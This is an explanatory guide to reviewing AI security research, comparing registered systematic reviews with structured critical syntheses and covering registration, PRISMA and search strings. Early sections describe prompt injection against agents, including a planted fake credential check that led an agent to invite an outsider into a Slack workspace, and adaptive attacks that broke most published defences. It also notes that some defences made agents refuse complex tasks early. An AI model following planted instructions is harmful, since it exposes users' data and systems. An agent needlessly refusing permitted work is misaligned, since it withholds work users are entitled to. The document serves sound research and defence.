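# Reviewing fast-growing AI security research: structured critical syntheses and registered systematic reviews

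## What a review of AI security research has to establish

AI security research studies how people deliberately make AI systems misbehave and how the builders of those systems can prevent it. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and agents, which are language models that can also use tools to do things like send email, edit files or run code. Researchers post papers faster than any one person can read them, so most people who need the findings depend on reviews. In a registered systematic review, the reviewers deposit a dated plan in a public registry and then try to find and appraise every study that meets the plan's criteria. In a structured critical synthesis, which computer security conferences publish under the name systematization of knowledge (SoK), the reviewers state their questions, sources and coding scheme, but they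 choose studies for what they add to an argument and don't claim to include them all. Readers of either kind of review need to learn who attacked which system, what methods they used, and how often the attack worked.

### Attacks, defences and threat models

An attack is an attempt to make a system do something its developer or user does not want. A defence is any measure that lowers the attacker's chances of success. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's.

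Agents are especially exposed to prompt injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why by following the agent's working loop. The agent receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may look up background documents and reason about a plan. It then picks a tool, the surrounding software runs that tool, and the result goes back into the agent's context, the text the model reads before its next step. That result can contain words written by a stranger, in a web page or an incoming email. Markers separate trusted from untrusted parts of the context, but the model reads everything as one sequence and nothing enforces the boundary.

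*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes an injection that illustrates this. The attacker disguised the planted text as an access rule requiring the agent to complete a credential check before continuing. The steps of the check were to invite an outsider to the company's Slack workspace and add them to a channel. The defence repeated the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model would not lose track of it. This failed because the attacker had presented the malicious steps as a condition for doing what the user wanted.

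In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model produces something its developer meant it to refuse. Nasr and colleagues add that jailbreaks mostly concern content that could harm the public, while injections harm particular people by leaking their data or deleting their files.

Wang and colleagues sort defences into three levels according to where they act in the system: the text going into the model, the model itself, and the actions the agent tries to execute.

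Whether a defence works depends on the threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute on them directly. A black-box attacker can only send queries, and sees either the model's scores for each possible next word or only the finished output. Among the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 9 assume white-box access and 28 assume black-box access. A developer who keeps a model's parameters secret is less exposed to the attacks in those 9 papers, though an attacker may still build an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one.

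Researchers fix a static attack in advance and reuse it regardless of the defence they are testing, whereas an attacker designs or tunes an adaptive attack against that particular defence.

### Attack success rate

Nearly every paper in the field reports its results as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = (successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks) × 100%

Suppose a team sends an agent 200 emails with planted instructions, and the agent follows the instructions in 80 of them, or 40%. The team then adds a filter and sends the same 200 emails, and the agent follows the instructions in 6, or 3%.

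An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and both numbers depend on choices. A judge, which may be a person, a simple search for certain strings, or another language model, decides what counts as a success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the judge as an often highly imperfect stand-in for the standard that researchers care about. Researchers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. If each try at a goal works one time in ten, independently of the others, counting single tries gives a rate of 10%. If the attacker gets ten tries per goal and one hit is enough, the same attack on the same model has a success rate of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the careless use of such figures to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with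 three-year survival under the old one, and they found equivalent comparisons in well-cited jailbreaking papers.

### Why this literature is hard to review

Much AI security research first appears as preprints, which researchers post online, usually in the arXiv repository, before any journal or conference has assessed them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), which covers a neighbouring field, includes 227 papers, 83 of them from arXiv. A reviewer who searched only the leading conferences would find far fewer papers. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) covers the main security and software engineering conferences of 2023 and 2024 and includes 72 papers, of which only a little over half concern the security or safety of the models themselves. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) counts 239 arXiv papers from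 the same two years that describe attacks on language models.

A review can therefore hardly leave out preprints, but it needs a rule for choosing which ones to include. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) searched five academic search services up to August 2026 and, because the field moves so fast, also included high-quality preprints with many citations. This is a reasonable compromise, but it favours older preprints because citations take time to build up. Reviews need preprints to cover the newest work, which this rule is more likely to exclude.

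Papers also use different names for the same attack. One of the best-known attacks, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when the attacker appends it. Iyer and colleagues found GCG under 29 names in 376 papers, and another attack, AutoDAN, under 11 names in 259 papers. Merging such variants reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks to 2,521 distinct ones. Reviewers who search for an attack by a single name will therefore miss papers, and counting names will overstate the variety of attacks.

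The broad categories are inconsistent too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on AI. It classes jailbreaking as a direct attack by the user, but elsewhere also lists it among indirect injections. The classification affects which studies a review includes. In *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking*, Correia, Achjian and colleagues (2026) follow NIST and count defences against jailbreaks as defences against prompt injection, which gives them 88 studies. Wang and colleagues, who collected attacks, excluded papers on jailbreaking agents. Both teams say they are reviewing prompt injection, and neither is wrong, but readers can't compare their totals.

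A review also has to establish which version of a language model each experiment tested, and with what settings. Vendors replace their products quickly, and the database that Iyer and colleagues used lists vulnerabilities for 803 different models. Nasr and colleagues point out that many teams test their defences with fixed sets of attack prompts that worked on an earlier model when they were first published. If the newer model resists those prompts even without the defence, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that the defence works.

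A defence's reported strength depends on the attacks used to test it. Nasr and colleagues ran new attacks on 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed use automatic search to write the malicious text, while defence papers still test mainly against hand-written templates. A reviewer who copies a success rate from an abstract is therefore also accepting the paper's choice of attacks.

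### How fast the literature grows

Nobody has a complete count of this literature, and the partial counts measure different things. Iyer and colleagues used Promptfoo's public database of language-model security papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives figures for papers accepted at six AI conferences. Two narrower reviews, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), give yearly counts of the papers they collected. The second covers language models that grade the output of other systems.

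The longest-running count is of papers on adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered so that a model makes mistakes on them. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of these papers. Carlini (2018), a page he last updated in November 2019, put the list at more than 1,000 papers. It stopped in September 2025 at 13,697 entries. A research group explains in Waseda University's *New pages* that it has continued the list since then with a program trained on Carlini's entries.

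| Counted by | Subject | Papers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues | Attacks on language models in use, arXiv only | 45 in 2023; 194 in 2024; 365 in 2025; 259 in 2026, from a database they accessed on 10 April | A language model extracted the attacks from each paper in the database; papers without any dropped out |
| Stanford HAI | Security and safety of AI, six AI conferences | 276 in 2023; 521 in 2024; 641 in 2025 | Keywords in accepted papers |
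| Waseda University | Adversarial examples, arXiv only | 2,806 from 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026 | A text classifier scores each paper; the list keeps those at 40% or above |
| *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* | Security of agents | 31 in 2025; 22 from January to April 2026 | Reviewers screened papers against stated criteria |
| *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* | Security of models that act as judges | 3 in 2024; 33 in 2025 | Reviewers' own selection |

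Growth is plain wherever the years allow a comparison, but I would not lean on any single figure.

Iyer and colleagues checked their database against an independent survey and found that it held only 8 of the 26 in-scope attack papers the survey cited. If that sample is typical, the true numbers are about three times as high. Their 2026 figure is about 2.6 papers a day, up from one a day in 2025, though part of the increase may come from the database's maintainers collecting recent papers more thoroughly. Stanford HAI's total excludes security conferences and includes safety work that involves no attacker. The Waseda list overcounts because, judging by their titles, some of its 226 papers for August 2026 have little to do with adversarial examples. One, which the classifier scored at 71%, is about detecting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil.

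The number of reviews is also growing. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) collected 198 papers on attacks and defences and in the process found 81 earlier surveys and related studies.

### Who uses reviews, and for what

Researchers use a review to decide what to work on and which earlier methods to compare their own with. They need good coverage, because a missed paper can lead them to waste a project. Iyer and colleagues examined 76 doubtful claims that an attack was new and corrected 33. In 5 of those cases, someone else had already published the attack and the later paper did not credit them. Researchers also use reviews to find gaps. The same team divided attacks into 24 combinations of target and technique and found that six public benchmarks together cover at most 6 of them.

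Correia and colleagues wrote their catalogue partly for developers who have to choose a defence for a product. It lists each defence's reported effectiveness on particular models and attack collections, and marks whether the code is open and whether the defence works with any model. Developers also need to know how a defence affects the agent's usefulness, speed and computing needs. Wang and colleagues ran 8 defences themselves and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Some of those that control the agent's actions increased computation to as much as three times the baseline, and others made the agent refuse complex tasks early. A defence can bring the attack success rate near zero by making the agent do nothing, so developers should also check the usefulness figure.

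Standards bodies decide which attacks and countermeasures to name and define, and sometimes which countermeasures to expect of industry. According to the OECD, the NIST taxonomy rests on an extensive literature review, expert consultation and original research. Vassilev and colleagues intend it to inform other standards and future practice guides, and in a presentation of the 2025 edition Vassilev also mentions university courses and products that check compliance. Wording matters more in such a document than in an ordinary survey because other people build on it. Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompt injection" and "direct prompting attack" interchangeably in two places, but in a third they treat direct prompt injection as a subset of direct prompting attacks. Correia and colleagues had to choose one reading, and explain it in a footnote, to define which papers their own review covered.

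## Choosing a registered systematic review or a structured critical synthesis

A registered systematic review suits a question such as how often published defences against prompt injection fail against adaptive attacks. Answering it requires every relevant experiment, because any missing one could change the answer. If a team instead wants to know why the published figures disagree so much, a structured critical synthesis is a better fit. The team then needs papers that disagree in informative ways, and another paper that resembles the ones it already has adds little.

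Ralph and Baltes (2022), in *Paving the Way for Mature Secondary Research*, distinguish seven kinds of literature review in software engineering and point out that researchers use "systematic review" in two senses. In the broad sense, reviewers select studies by a systematic, repeatable process. In the narrower medical sense, they also pool the numerical results statistically (meta-analysis). The broad sense fits AI security better, because experiments in the field are rarely similar enough for reviewers to pool their results.

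### The registered systematic review, step by step

For a registered systematic review, the team first writes a protocol that specifies one research question, the databases and search terms, the eligibility criteria, the fields of the extraction form and the method for combining results. For prompt injection, the question might be how often attacks still succeed against a published defence when researchers adapt the attacks to it. The team would then have to decide whether to include jailbreak defences and preprints, and what a paper must report for its attack to count as adaptive. The team deposits the protocol in a public registry, which records the date, before it starts screening papers.

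The team then runs the searches, removes duplicates, screens titles and abstracts, reads the remaining papers in full, fills in the extraction form for each and combines the results. Ralph and Baltes list ways to find studies that a database search misses, including citation chasing, searching preprint servers and dissertations, and writing to known authors for unpublished manuscripts. Many software engineering teams follow the 2007 guidelines by Barbara Kitchenham and Stuart Charters, which adapt medical practice and divide a review into planning, conducting and reporting.

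Partway through, the team may learn that some researchers call the attack "tool poisoning". It can reasonably add the term, run the search again and record the change with its date and reason. A change made after the team has seen the results deserves more suspicion. For example, after seeing that papers with white-box attackers report the highest success rates, the team might decide that such attackers are unrealistic and drop those papers. The decision may be sensible, but it makes the defences look stronger, so readers need to know that it came late. They can find out by comparing the finished review with the dated protocol.

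At the end, the team claims to have looked for every eligible study up to its evidence cutoff and to have applied the same rules to all of them. It publishes the number of papers at each stage, the list of included studies, the completed extraction forms and an answer. The answer may be disappointing, for example that only a handful of defences have ever faced an adaptive attack. If the studies measure the same or overlapping variables, the team can go on to a meta-analysis. Ralph and Baltes insist that a team doing so must judge the quality of each study, and either exclude the weak ones or account for quality in the statistical model.

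### The structured critical synthesis, step by step

A team writing a structured critical synthesis fixes less in advance than one doing a registered systematic review. It states its questions, where it will look for papers, and a first version of its coding scheme, which lists the features it will record for each paper. A paper that contradicts the emerging view is more useful to include than another that agrees with it.

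The team can change the coding scheme as it reads. It might begin by sorting defences by where they act in the system, then notice that the attacker's budget explains more of the disagreement. It would then add a field for the budget and recode the papers it has already read. These changes are part of the method, but the team should still report them, because a scheme developed from the evidence will fit that evidence well.

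In Ralph and Baltes' list, the type of review closest to a structured critical synthesis is the critical review, in which researchers analyse a sample of papers to support an argument. Their example is a review of grounded theory, a method for building theories from qualitative data, that criticised software engineering researchers for saying they had used the method when they had not. Showing that this happens and matters did not require examining every paper. Ralph and Baltes think a random sample from selected leading journals and conferences can be enough for this purpose, and they ask peer reviewers not to demand that critical reviews be complete.

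The risk in a structured critical synthesis is that the team picks papers that suit it. Ralph and Baltes raise this objection against ad hoc reviews, such as the "related work" section of an ordinary paper, where authors select whatever they find useful. They think such reviews cannot support statements like "most objects have property P". The synthesis improves on an ad hoc review because its team publishes the coding scheme and applies it to every paper. But if the team chose the papers by judgement, the synthesis still cannot support such statements. If twenty defences chosen by judgement all failed in a certain way, that shows defences can fail that way, but not what share of all defences would.

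*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, covers 22 studies, 16 of single agents and 6 of multi-agent systems, and 11 benchmarks, 10 of which target single agents. The reviewers derive 13 open research questions from the gaps, but rightly add that these gaps do not show that research is missing outside their corpus. Many reviewers omit this caveat, and papers that cite them then report "we found few studies" as "few studies exist".

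Scoping reviews and rapid reviews use parts of the systematic design. In a scoping review, which software engineers usually call a systematic mapping study, the team searches systematically and sorts the papers into categories but does not combine their findings. In a rapid review, the team takes shortcuts, such as searching a single database or skipping citation chasing, to finish sooner. Ralph and Baltes see scoping reviews as works in progress that belong in workshops, and they accept a rapid review only when somebody faces an imminent decision and waiting for a full review would do harm.

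### What registration involves

According to *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a register entry contains the key elements of the protocol and remains permanently public, along with any later amendments. Readers can then compare what the team planned with what it reported. Registration also helps other teams avoid repeating the same review, which matters in a field crowded with surveys.

Pieper and Rombey (2022), in *Where to prospectively register a systematic review*, compared the five registers that were open to everyone in early 2021.

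| Register | What it accepts | Cost | Required fields | Staff check entries | Keeps earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSPERO | Systematic reviews with a direct health-related outcome | Free | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Research Registry | Systematic reviews and meta-analyses in any field | £99 | 28 | Yes, after publication | No |
| INPLASY | Systematic and scoping reviews in any field | $20.90, and $8.90 for an update | 24 | Yes, within 48 hours | Yes |
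| OSF Registries | Any type of study | Free | 5 or 13, depending on the form | No | Yes |
| protocols.io | Any type of study | Free | No set structure | No | Yes |

PROSPERO is by far the largest registry, with 106,828 records at the time, but a review of prompt injection has no health outcome, so it does not qualify. OSF Registries, run by the non-profit Center for Open Science, is the practical choice for most computing teams. *Increasing the transparency of systematic reviews* presents an OSF registration form for any discipline and any type of review, as a fallback for teams without a specialised form. Teams writing a structured critical synthesis could also use it to deposit their questions, their pool of sources and the first version of their coding scheme.

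OSF and protocols.io are free and open, but nobody there checks an entry for completeness, so a team can register two vague paragraphs and truthfully call its review registered. Teams can also upload a dated protocol to a general repository such as Zenodo, which Pieper and Rombey do not count as a register. AsPredicted produces a dated document that stays private until the author releases it. The date proves when the team wrote the plan, but readers cannot know whether the team wrote other plans and kept them private.

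How a team amends its registration depends on the register. If the register keeps versions, the team files a new one and the old one remains visible. Research Registry did not offer this in 2021, so a team using it would need its own dated log. In either case, PRISMA 2020 calls for the team to describe and explain the changes in the published review, since few readers will compare versions themselves.

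When a review is registered matters as much as whether it is registered. At its launch, PROSPERO advised teams to register before formal screening but accepted reviews up to the end of data extraction, according to *The nuts and bolts of PROSPERO*. *A rapid review of challenges and opportunities related to diversity and inclusion*, a study of academics in the health sciences, searched its databases in November 2021 and was registered on OSF in July 2022, after data extraction but before analysis. *Dignity of Older Adults in Long-Term Care Facilities* was registered after analysis, in an OSF category meant for that situation, and openly reports this. Registering that late still makes a review easier to find, but it cannot show that the results didn't influence the plan. Readers can check for late registration by comparing the registration date with the search date.

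Evidence on whether registration improves reviews comes mostly from medicine, and it is weaker than the enthusiasm for registration suggests. *Association Between Prospective Registration and Quality of Systematic Reviews* covers a random sample of 238 reviews about type 2 diabetes, drawn from 1,196, of which only 33 were registered. The registered reviews included a meta-analysis more often than the unregistered ones (94% against 86%) and appeared less often in journals with an impact factor below 5 (64% against 76%). The two groups therefore differed in more than registration. Teams that register may also have more money or better statistical help, and with only 33 registered reviews, it is hard to separate these influences from the effect of registration.

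Registered teams also depart from their plans. *Evaluating characteristics of PROSPERO records as predictors of eventual publication* cites a study by Tricco and colleagues, who found that a third of reviews in PROSPERO had changed their primary outcome, the main result the team set out to measure, or had never specified one. Registration did not prevent this, but it made these cases possible to count, provided the entries had enough detail. Booth, Mitchell and colleagues (2020) checked 439 entries against a 19-item list of protocol standards in *An assessment of the extent to which the contents of PROSPERO records...*, and note that for many reviews the entry is the only public account of the planned methods.

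### Registered, systematic and PRISMA-compliant

A review can be registered, systematic, or reported according to PRISMA 2020 without being either of the other two, though people often treat the three as a single mark of quality. Registration concerns when a team made its plan public, while "systematic" describes how the team found and selected its studies. PRISMA 2020 (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses) is a checklist of what the team should disclose in the finished article, with a flow diagram for the number of papers at each stage.

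A review can comply fully with PRISMA without being registered. Under item 24a of the checklist, authors give the name of the register and the registration number, or state that they did not register the review.

PRISMA is a reporting checklist, but it is easy to mistake for a review method. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), which covers automated ways of attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, reports using PRISMA to identify, screen and select studies. The checklist does not specify which databases to search, how many people should screen, or what counts as a relevant paper. Kitchenham and Charters' guidelines cover how to conduct a review, so a computing team could follow them for the work and PRISMA for the write-up. When a paper says only that it "followed PRISMA", the reader still has to look for the search terms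 and selection criteria.

A review with "systematic" in its title may not have been done systematically. *Reviewing the literature, how systematic is systematic?* examined 17 reviews that one pharmacy journal published between 2010 and 2015. It found no protocol, no sign of teamwork and no clear search strategy in one that has "systematic review" in its title, a review of whether patients take long-term medication as prescribed. Greyson, Rafferty and colleagues (2019) argue in *Systematic review searches must be systematic, comprehensive, and transparent* that the label's prestige encourages authors to use it for searches that don't merit it.

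Reporting a weak procedure openly does not make it stronger. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (2026), a study that includes a review of earlier work, reports that one reviewer did all the screening and extraction and that complete search exports and screening counts are unavailable. Readers need to know this, but without those records nobody can repeat the selection or say how many papers it left out.

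### The SoK tradition

*Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*, an online archive of SoK papers, traces the form to a workshop on the science of security that US government agencies held in November 2008. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference in the field, has included SoK papers since 2010. Four other venues followed between 2017 and 2024, including a conference on secure machine learning in 2023 and the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024. The archive includes papers that argue a case, as their titles suggest, such as a 2024 SoK on pitfalls in evaluating black-box attacks and a 2025 SoK titled "Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)".

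According to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's call for papers for 2027, an SoK can provide an important new viewpoint on an established, major research area, support or challenge a long-held belief in such an area with compelling evidence, or present a convincing and comprehensive new taxonomy. The organisers may reject surveys without such insights before full review. They hold SoKs to the same standards as research papers, but accept them for their treatment of existing work and their value to the community, and disregard any new experimental results.

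These requirements concern the argument. The call's SoK passage sets no rules for databases, search terms, screening or protocols, so an SoK may rest on a thorough search or on its authors' own reading, and the label doesn't show which. Ruohonen's (2024) SoK on the principle that systems should be secure by default used a method much closer to a mapping study, with a stated search string, four exclusion criteria and 148 papers from the ACM and IEEE digital libraries. Ruohonen searched only those two libraries because preliminary queries returned too many papers, and included only peer-reviewed work. In AI security, the same limits would exclude many of the newest papers.

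The conference limits submissions to 13 pages of main text, and an SoK's references do not count towards the total length. Authors can therefore cite several hundred papers while discussing perhaps a few dozen, so a long bibliography is poor evidence that they analysed everything in it. However, the conference publishes a short statement with each accepted paper, giving the reasons for acceptance and any remaining concerns, which journals rarely do for reviews.

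### Three reviews and what they call themselves

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a "structured literature synthesis" of research on testing models against adversarial examples. Talluri analysed nine sources in seven ways, from tracing how ideas pass between papers to listing assumptions that the papers share but never test. Talluri calls these methods of analysis "protocols", but they are unrelated to a registered plan. The selection criteria are clear: a peer-reviewed venue or widely adopted benchmark, direct relevance to evaluation methods, and a date between 2020 and 2026. The paper's account of its corpus does not describe a search or report how many papers were considered and rejected.

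Nine sources can be enough to find conflicts. Talluri identifies five contradictions, including one between the belief that a fixed set of attacks reliably measures robustness and evidence that new attacks change the ranking of defended models. A reader can check that contradiction against the papers concerned, and whether it holds doesn't depend on the rest of the corpus.

Talluri also claims to show what the adversarial evaluation community agrees on, but nine sources are far too few for that. Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples has more than 13,000 entries. The abstract describes all nine sources as peer-reviewed, but Talluri's table lists seven conference papers, a benchmark and a software toolkit. Each of the five research gaps that Talluri ranks also corresponds to a module of the testing software that the paper introduces. This may be sensible engineering, but someone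 without software to present might not have found the same five gaps.

Ulurmak and Kurban's *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is a much larger review of research on how well tests measure the abilities and safety of language models. They call it a "systematic narrative review" and say that it follows PRISMA 2020. They searched with five families of queries and found 2,734 records. After removing 527 duplicates, they screened 2,207, assessed 389 at full-text or source level and kept 373. The term fits because they selected studies systematically, then compared them in prose, as the experiments differed too much for a pooled estimate.

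The reported counts let readers question the search in ways they cannot with *AUTO-ART*. Ulurmak and Kurban list eleven search services and report that Scopus and Web of Science, which they added on 2 July 2026, returned a combined 2,497 raw records. If the total of 2,734 includes those records, the other nine services, including arXiv, contributed only 237. That is surprisingly few for a subject with so many preprints. The search exports might explain the low number, but they are in the supplementary material according to the methods section, while the search record is available on request according to the data statement.

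Ulurmak and Kurban also write that they judged the studies against prespecified criteria. The protocol is available only on request, and neither the methods section nor the data statement mentions a registration, so nothing public shows that the criteria were set in advance. *EvalSafetyGap* otherwise comes close to a systematic review in its selection and reporting. It is also partly a critical synthesis, because Ulurmak and Kurban use the studies to build their own framework, which they cautiously call an organising hypothesis.

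Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) carried out a rapid review in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. They wanted methods for finding security threats in systems that use generative AI, so that they could try some at a small company. They searched one database, Scopus, in June 2025 and found 337 candidate papers. Screening titles and abstracts left 137, and reading the full texts left 8. One author coded these papers and another checked the coding.

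Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues justify the shortcuts by the newness of the topic and their exploratory purpose. Ralph and Baltes would probably not accept this, since nobody faced an urgent decision. *Teaching Literature Reviewing for Software Engineering Research* (2024) repeats Ralph and Baltes's position and gives a reason: topics in software engineering rarely have so many studies that a full review would take more than a year. That is no longer true of AI security as a whole, but it may still be true of narrow questions, such as which methods exist for modelling threats to generative AI. However, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues needed a few usable methods and did not claim to have found them all, so missing a paper would do little harm.

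Their paper also shows the value of publishing the extracted data. They set out to test methods that were designed for generative AI and had a case study. They report that only two qualified, so they relaxed the case-study condition to admit a third. But their own table lists only a proof of concept for one of the first two, and it lists a case study for the third. The error does not change which three methods they tested, but readers can find it only because the paper includes the table.

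### The dispute over ranking

Medical researchers have argued for years about whether systematic reviews are simply better than narrative reviews, in which an expert chooses and interprets the literature without a fixed procedure. *A survey of prevalence of narrative and systematic reviews*, a study of five major medical journals, argues that a review without a predefined method cannot be reproduced, may be inherently biased, and arguably should not count as scientific work.

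This argument has force in AI security, where an author can accurately cite a dozen papers reporting attack success rates near zero to show that prompt injection defences work, or a dozen broken defences to show that they don't. A team that fixed its criteria before seeing the results has much less freedom to choose papers that support its view, and a second team can repeat its search to see whether the same papers turn up.

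Greenhalgh, Thorne and Malterud (2018), in *Time to challenge the spurious hierarchy of systematic over narrative reviews?*, reject the ranking of systematic reviews above narrative ones, arguing that the two serve different purposes and complement each other. Systematic reviewers answer narrow questions and mainly summarise data, while narrative reviewers interpret and criticise, and so deepen understanding. According to Science News' *Informed wisdom trumps rigid rules when it comes to medical evidence*, the same paper also argues that the label "systematic review" sometimes gives a mere aggregation of data more authority than it deserves. Petticrew (2015), writing from within the systematic review community, had already argued in *Time to rethink the systematic review catechism?* that systematic review principles work well for simpler questions but can be too narrow for complex ones.

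Correia and colleagues catalogued the effectiveness that 88 AI security studies reported, while Nasr and colleagues attacked only 12 defences themselves and broke most of them. The second study is more useful for deciding whether to believe a reported success rate. Collecting every study does not help if most of them share the same flaw, because even accurately extracted figures will carry that flaw into the review.

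Systematic reviewers can appraise studies as well as collect them, and the guidelines call for it. A team that extracts how each defence was attacked would expose the weak tests. But somebody first has to recognise that static attacks are a flaw worth extracting, and that recognition usually comes from critical work. However, the results for the 12 defences cannot be used to estimate what share of all published defences would fall. *Narrative Reviews* acknowledges a further limit, which is that different authors repeating a narrative review will probably reach different interpretations. It suggests that authors explain how their own perspective and experience shaped the selection. Readers can then allow for that influence, though they still cannot measure it.

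Neither side of the dispute has shown that one design generally produces more accurate conclusions. In AI security, reviewers can use a critical synthesis to identify what to measure and a systematic review to establish how common it is.

### Making the choice

According to *Can Systematic Reviews Inform GMO Risk Assessment and Risk Management?*, a systematic review needs a specific question from the start, a minimum number of people and usually months of work. It helps regulators only if there are enough sound primary studies. Choosing the question at the start is harder when a topic moves fast, because what people want to know may change while the team is still screening studies.

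There are plenty of studies of prompt injection defences, but many rely on static attacks. A team with a year and several members could register a systematic review restricted to adaptive tests and accept that it may include few studies. Two people with three months would do better to write a structured critical synthesis, in which they choose a varied set of defences, code how each was attacked, and avoid claims about what is true of most defences.

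If the considerations below conflict, the choice should depend on the type of question. A team that lacks the time or people for a systematic review should change its question, because a hurried search will not support a claim about how common something is. The durations in the table are rough guides.

| | Registered systematic review | Structured critical synthesis | Scoping review | Rapid review |
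|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | How often, how much or whether something works, such as the success rate of adaptive attacks on published defences | Why results conflict, which assumptions fail, how to classify a field | What researchers have studied, and where the gaps are | Which options are good enough for a decision now |
| Time | Many months, plus updating | A few months; can stop when new papers no longer change the argument | Several months for a broad topic | Weeks |
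| Team | At least two people who screen independently, ideally with help on searching and statistics | One expert can do it; a second person should check the coding | Two or more, because the number of papers is large | One or two, with a second person checking a sample |
| Maturity of the evidence | Enough sound studies that measure similar things | Established area with conflicting results or doubtful measurements | New or scattered area with unsettled terms | Any, provided the authors state which steps they skipped |

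## Setting the criteria and searching for papers

After choosing a design, a team decides which papers count as evidence and then searches for them. Even with a question as specific as how often adaptive attacks defeat published defences, two reviewers would soon disagree about which papers to include. One would keep a paper that breaks another team's defence, while the other would drop it because it proposes no defence of its own.

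### Turning the question into rules

*ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a set of guidelines for reviews that use AI tools, tells reviewers to write eligibility criteria "as decision rules, not as aspirational prose". A decision rule specifies what to look for and what to do in awkward cases, such as a conference abstract or a second analysis of old data. For example, "reports an attack success rate, or the counts needed to calculate one" is a decision rule because a reviewer can point to the line in the paper that satisfies it. "Robust defences against prompt injection" is too vague, since reviewers would first have to agree on what robust means. The rules for the question above might look like this.

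| Element | Include the paper if | Awkward case and ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | It tests instructions that an outsider planted in text the model reads | The user is the attacker (jailbreaks): exclude, unless the paper reports injections separately |
| Defence | It tests at least one measure meant to lower the attack's success | The paper attacks a defence that other researchers built: include |
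| Adaptation | The testers designed or tuned an attack against that defence | The paper calls its attack adaptive but describes no changes: exclude, and list it by name |
| Result | It gives an attack success rate, or the counts behind one | It gives only a detector's overall accuracy: exclude, and record the reason |
| System | It tests a language model or an agent that reads text | The model also reads images: include the text results only |
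| Document | It is a peer-reviewed paper, a preprint or a technical report that describes its method | A blog post gives a headline figure and no method: exclude, but keep it as background |

Another team could reasonably include jailbreaks, as long as its protocol says so. Two reviewers can test the rules on about twenty papers and rewrite any rule they apply differently. Moghaddam and Alipour also suggest asking a language model to invent borderline cases, though they would let the model criticise the criteria but not write them.

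Correia and colleagues published their inclusion criteria in a table, which makes them easy to examine. A paper had to propose, implement and benchmark a defence against prompt injection for models that take and return text, and it had to be in English and free to read. The requirement to propose a defence excludes papers that only break existing ones. Those papers supply much of the evidence about adaptive attacks, so a catalogue without them will consist largely of researchers' tests of their own defences.

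Correia and colleagues did not follow the rule strictly. The 88 studies in their review include the papers that introduced three attacks, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR (in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model complies). They list these attacks as tools for evaluating defences, which is useful to developers, but citing the review as covering "88 defences" overstates the number.

Their requirement that papers be free to read has nothing to do with relevance. A team without a subscription can often find a preprint or ask the authors for a copy, and should exclude a paper because of its cost only after trying both.

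Wang and colleagues excluded papers on jailbreaks and general agent safety, but they ended their list of exclusions with "etc.", so nobody else can apply it. They included defences for language models in general, reasoning that these extend easily to agents. This rule is clear, and it helps explain why their collection is broader than its title suggests.

### Turning the rules into a search string

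A search string is a set of terms joined by OR and AND. A paper matches a group of terms joined by OR if it contains any of them, and it must match every group that the string joins by AND. Not every eligibility rule should become a search term. An abstract may never say whether the attacks were adaptive, so adding "adaptive" would throw away papers that qualify. It is safer to search only for what authors can hardly avoid naming, here the type of system and the type of attack, and to apply the other rules when reading:

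("language model" OR LLM OR "generative AI" OR "AI agent" OR chatbot) AND ("prompt injection" OR "injected instructions" OR "tool poisoning" OR "goal hijacking")

Each term added to a group finds more relevant papers and more irrelevant ones. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a balance between recall, the share of all relevant papers that the search finds, and precision, the share of retrieved papers that are relevant. A reviewer can estimate precision by reading a random sample of the results. If 5 out of 100 are relevant, precision is about 5%. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many relevant papers the search missed.

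Correia and colleagues collected keywords through an exploratory search on Google Scholar, then searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of papers in Scopus, Elsevier's subscription database. Their search string has six terms for the system, including "LLM", "GenAI" and "transformer", but only two for the attack, "prompt injection" and "jailbreak*", where the asterisk allows any ending. They sensibly left out words for defences, since authors may call a defence a guardrail, a filter, a detector or an alignment method.

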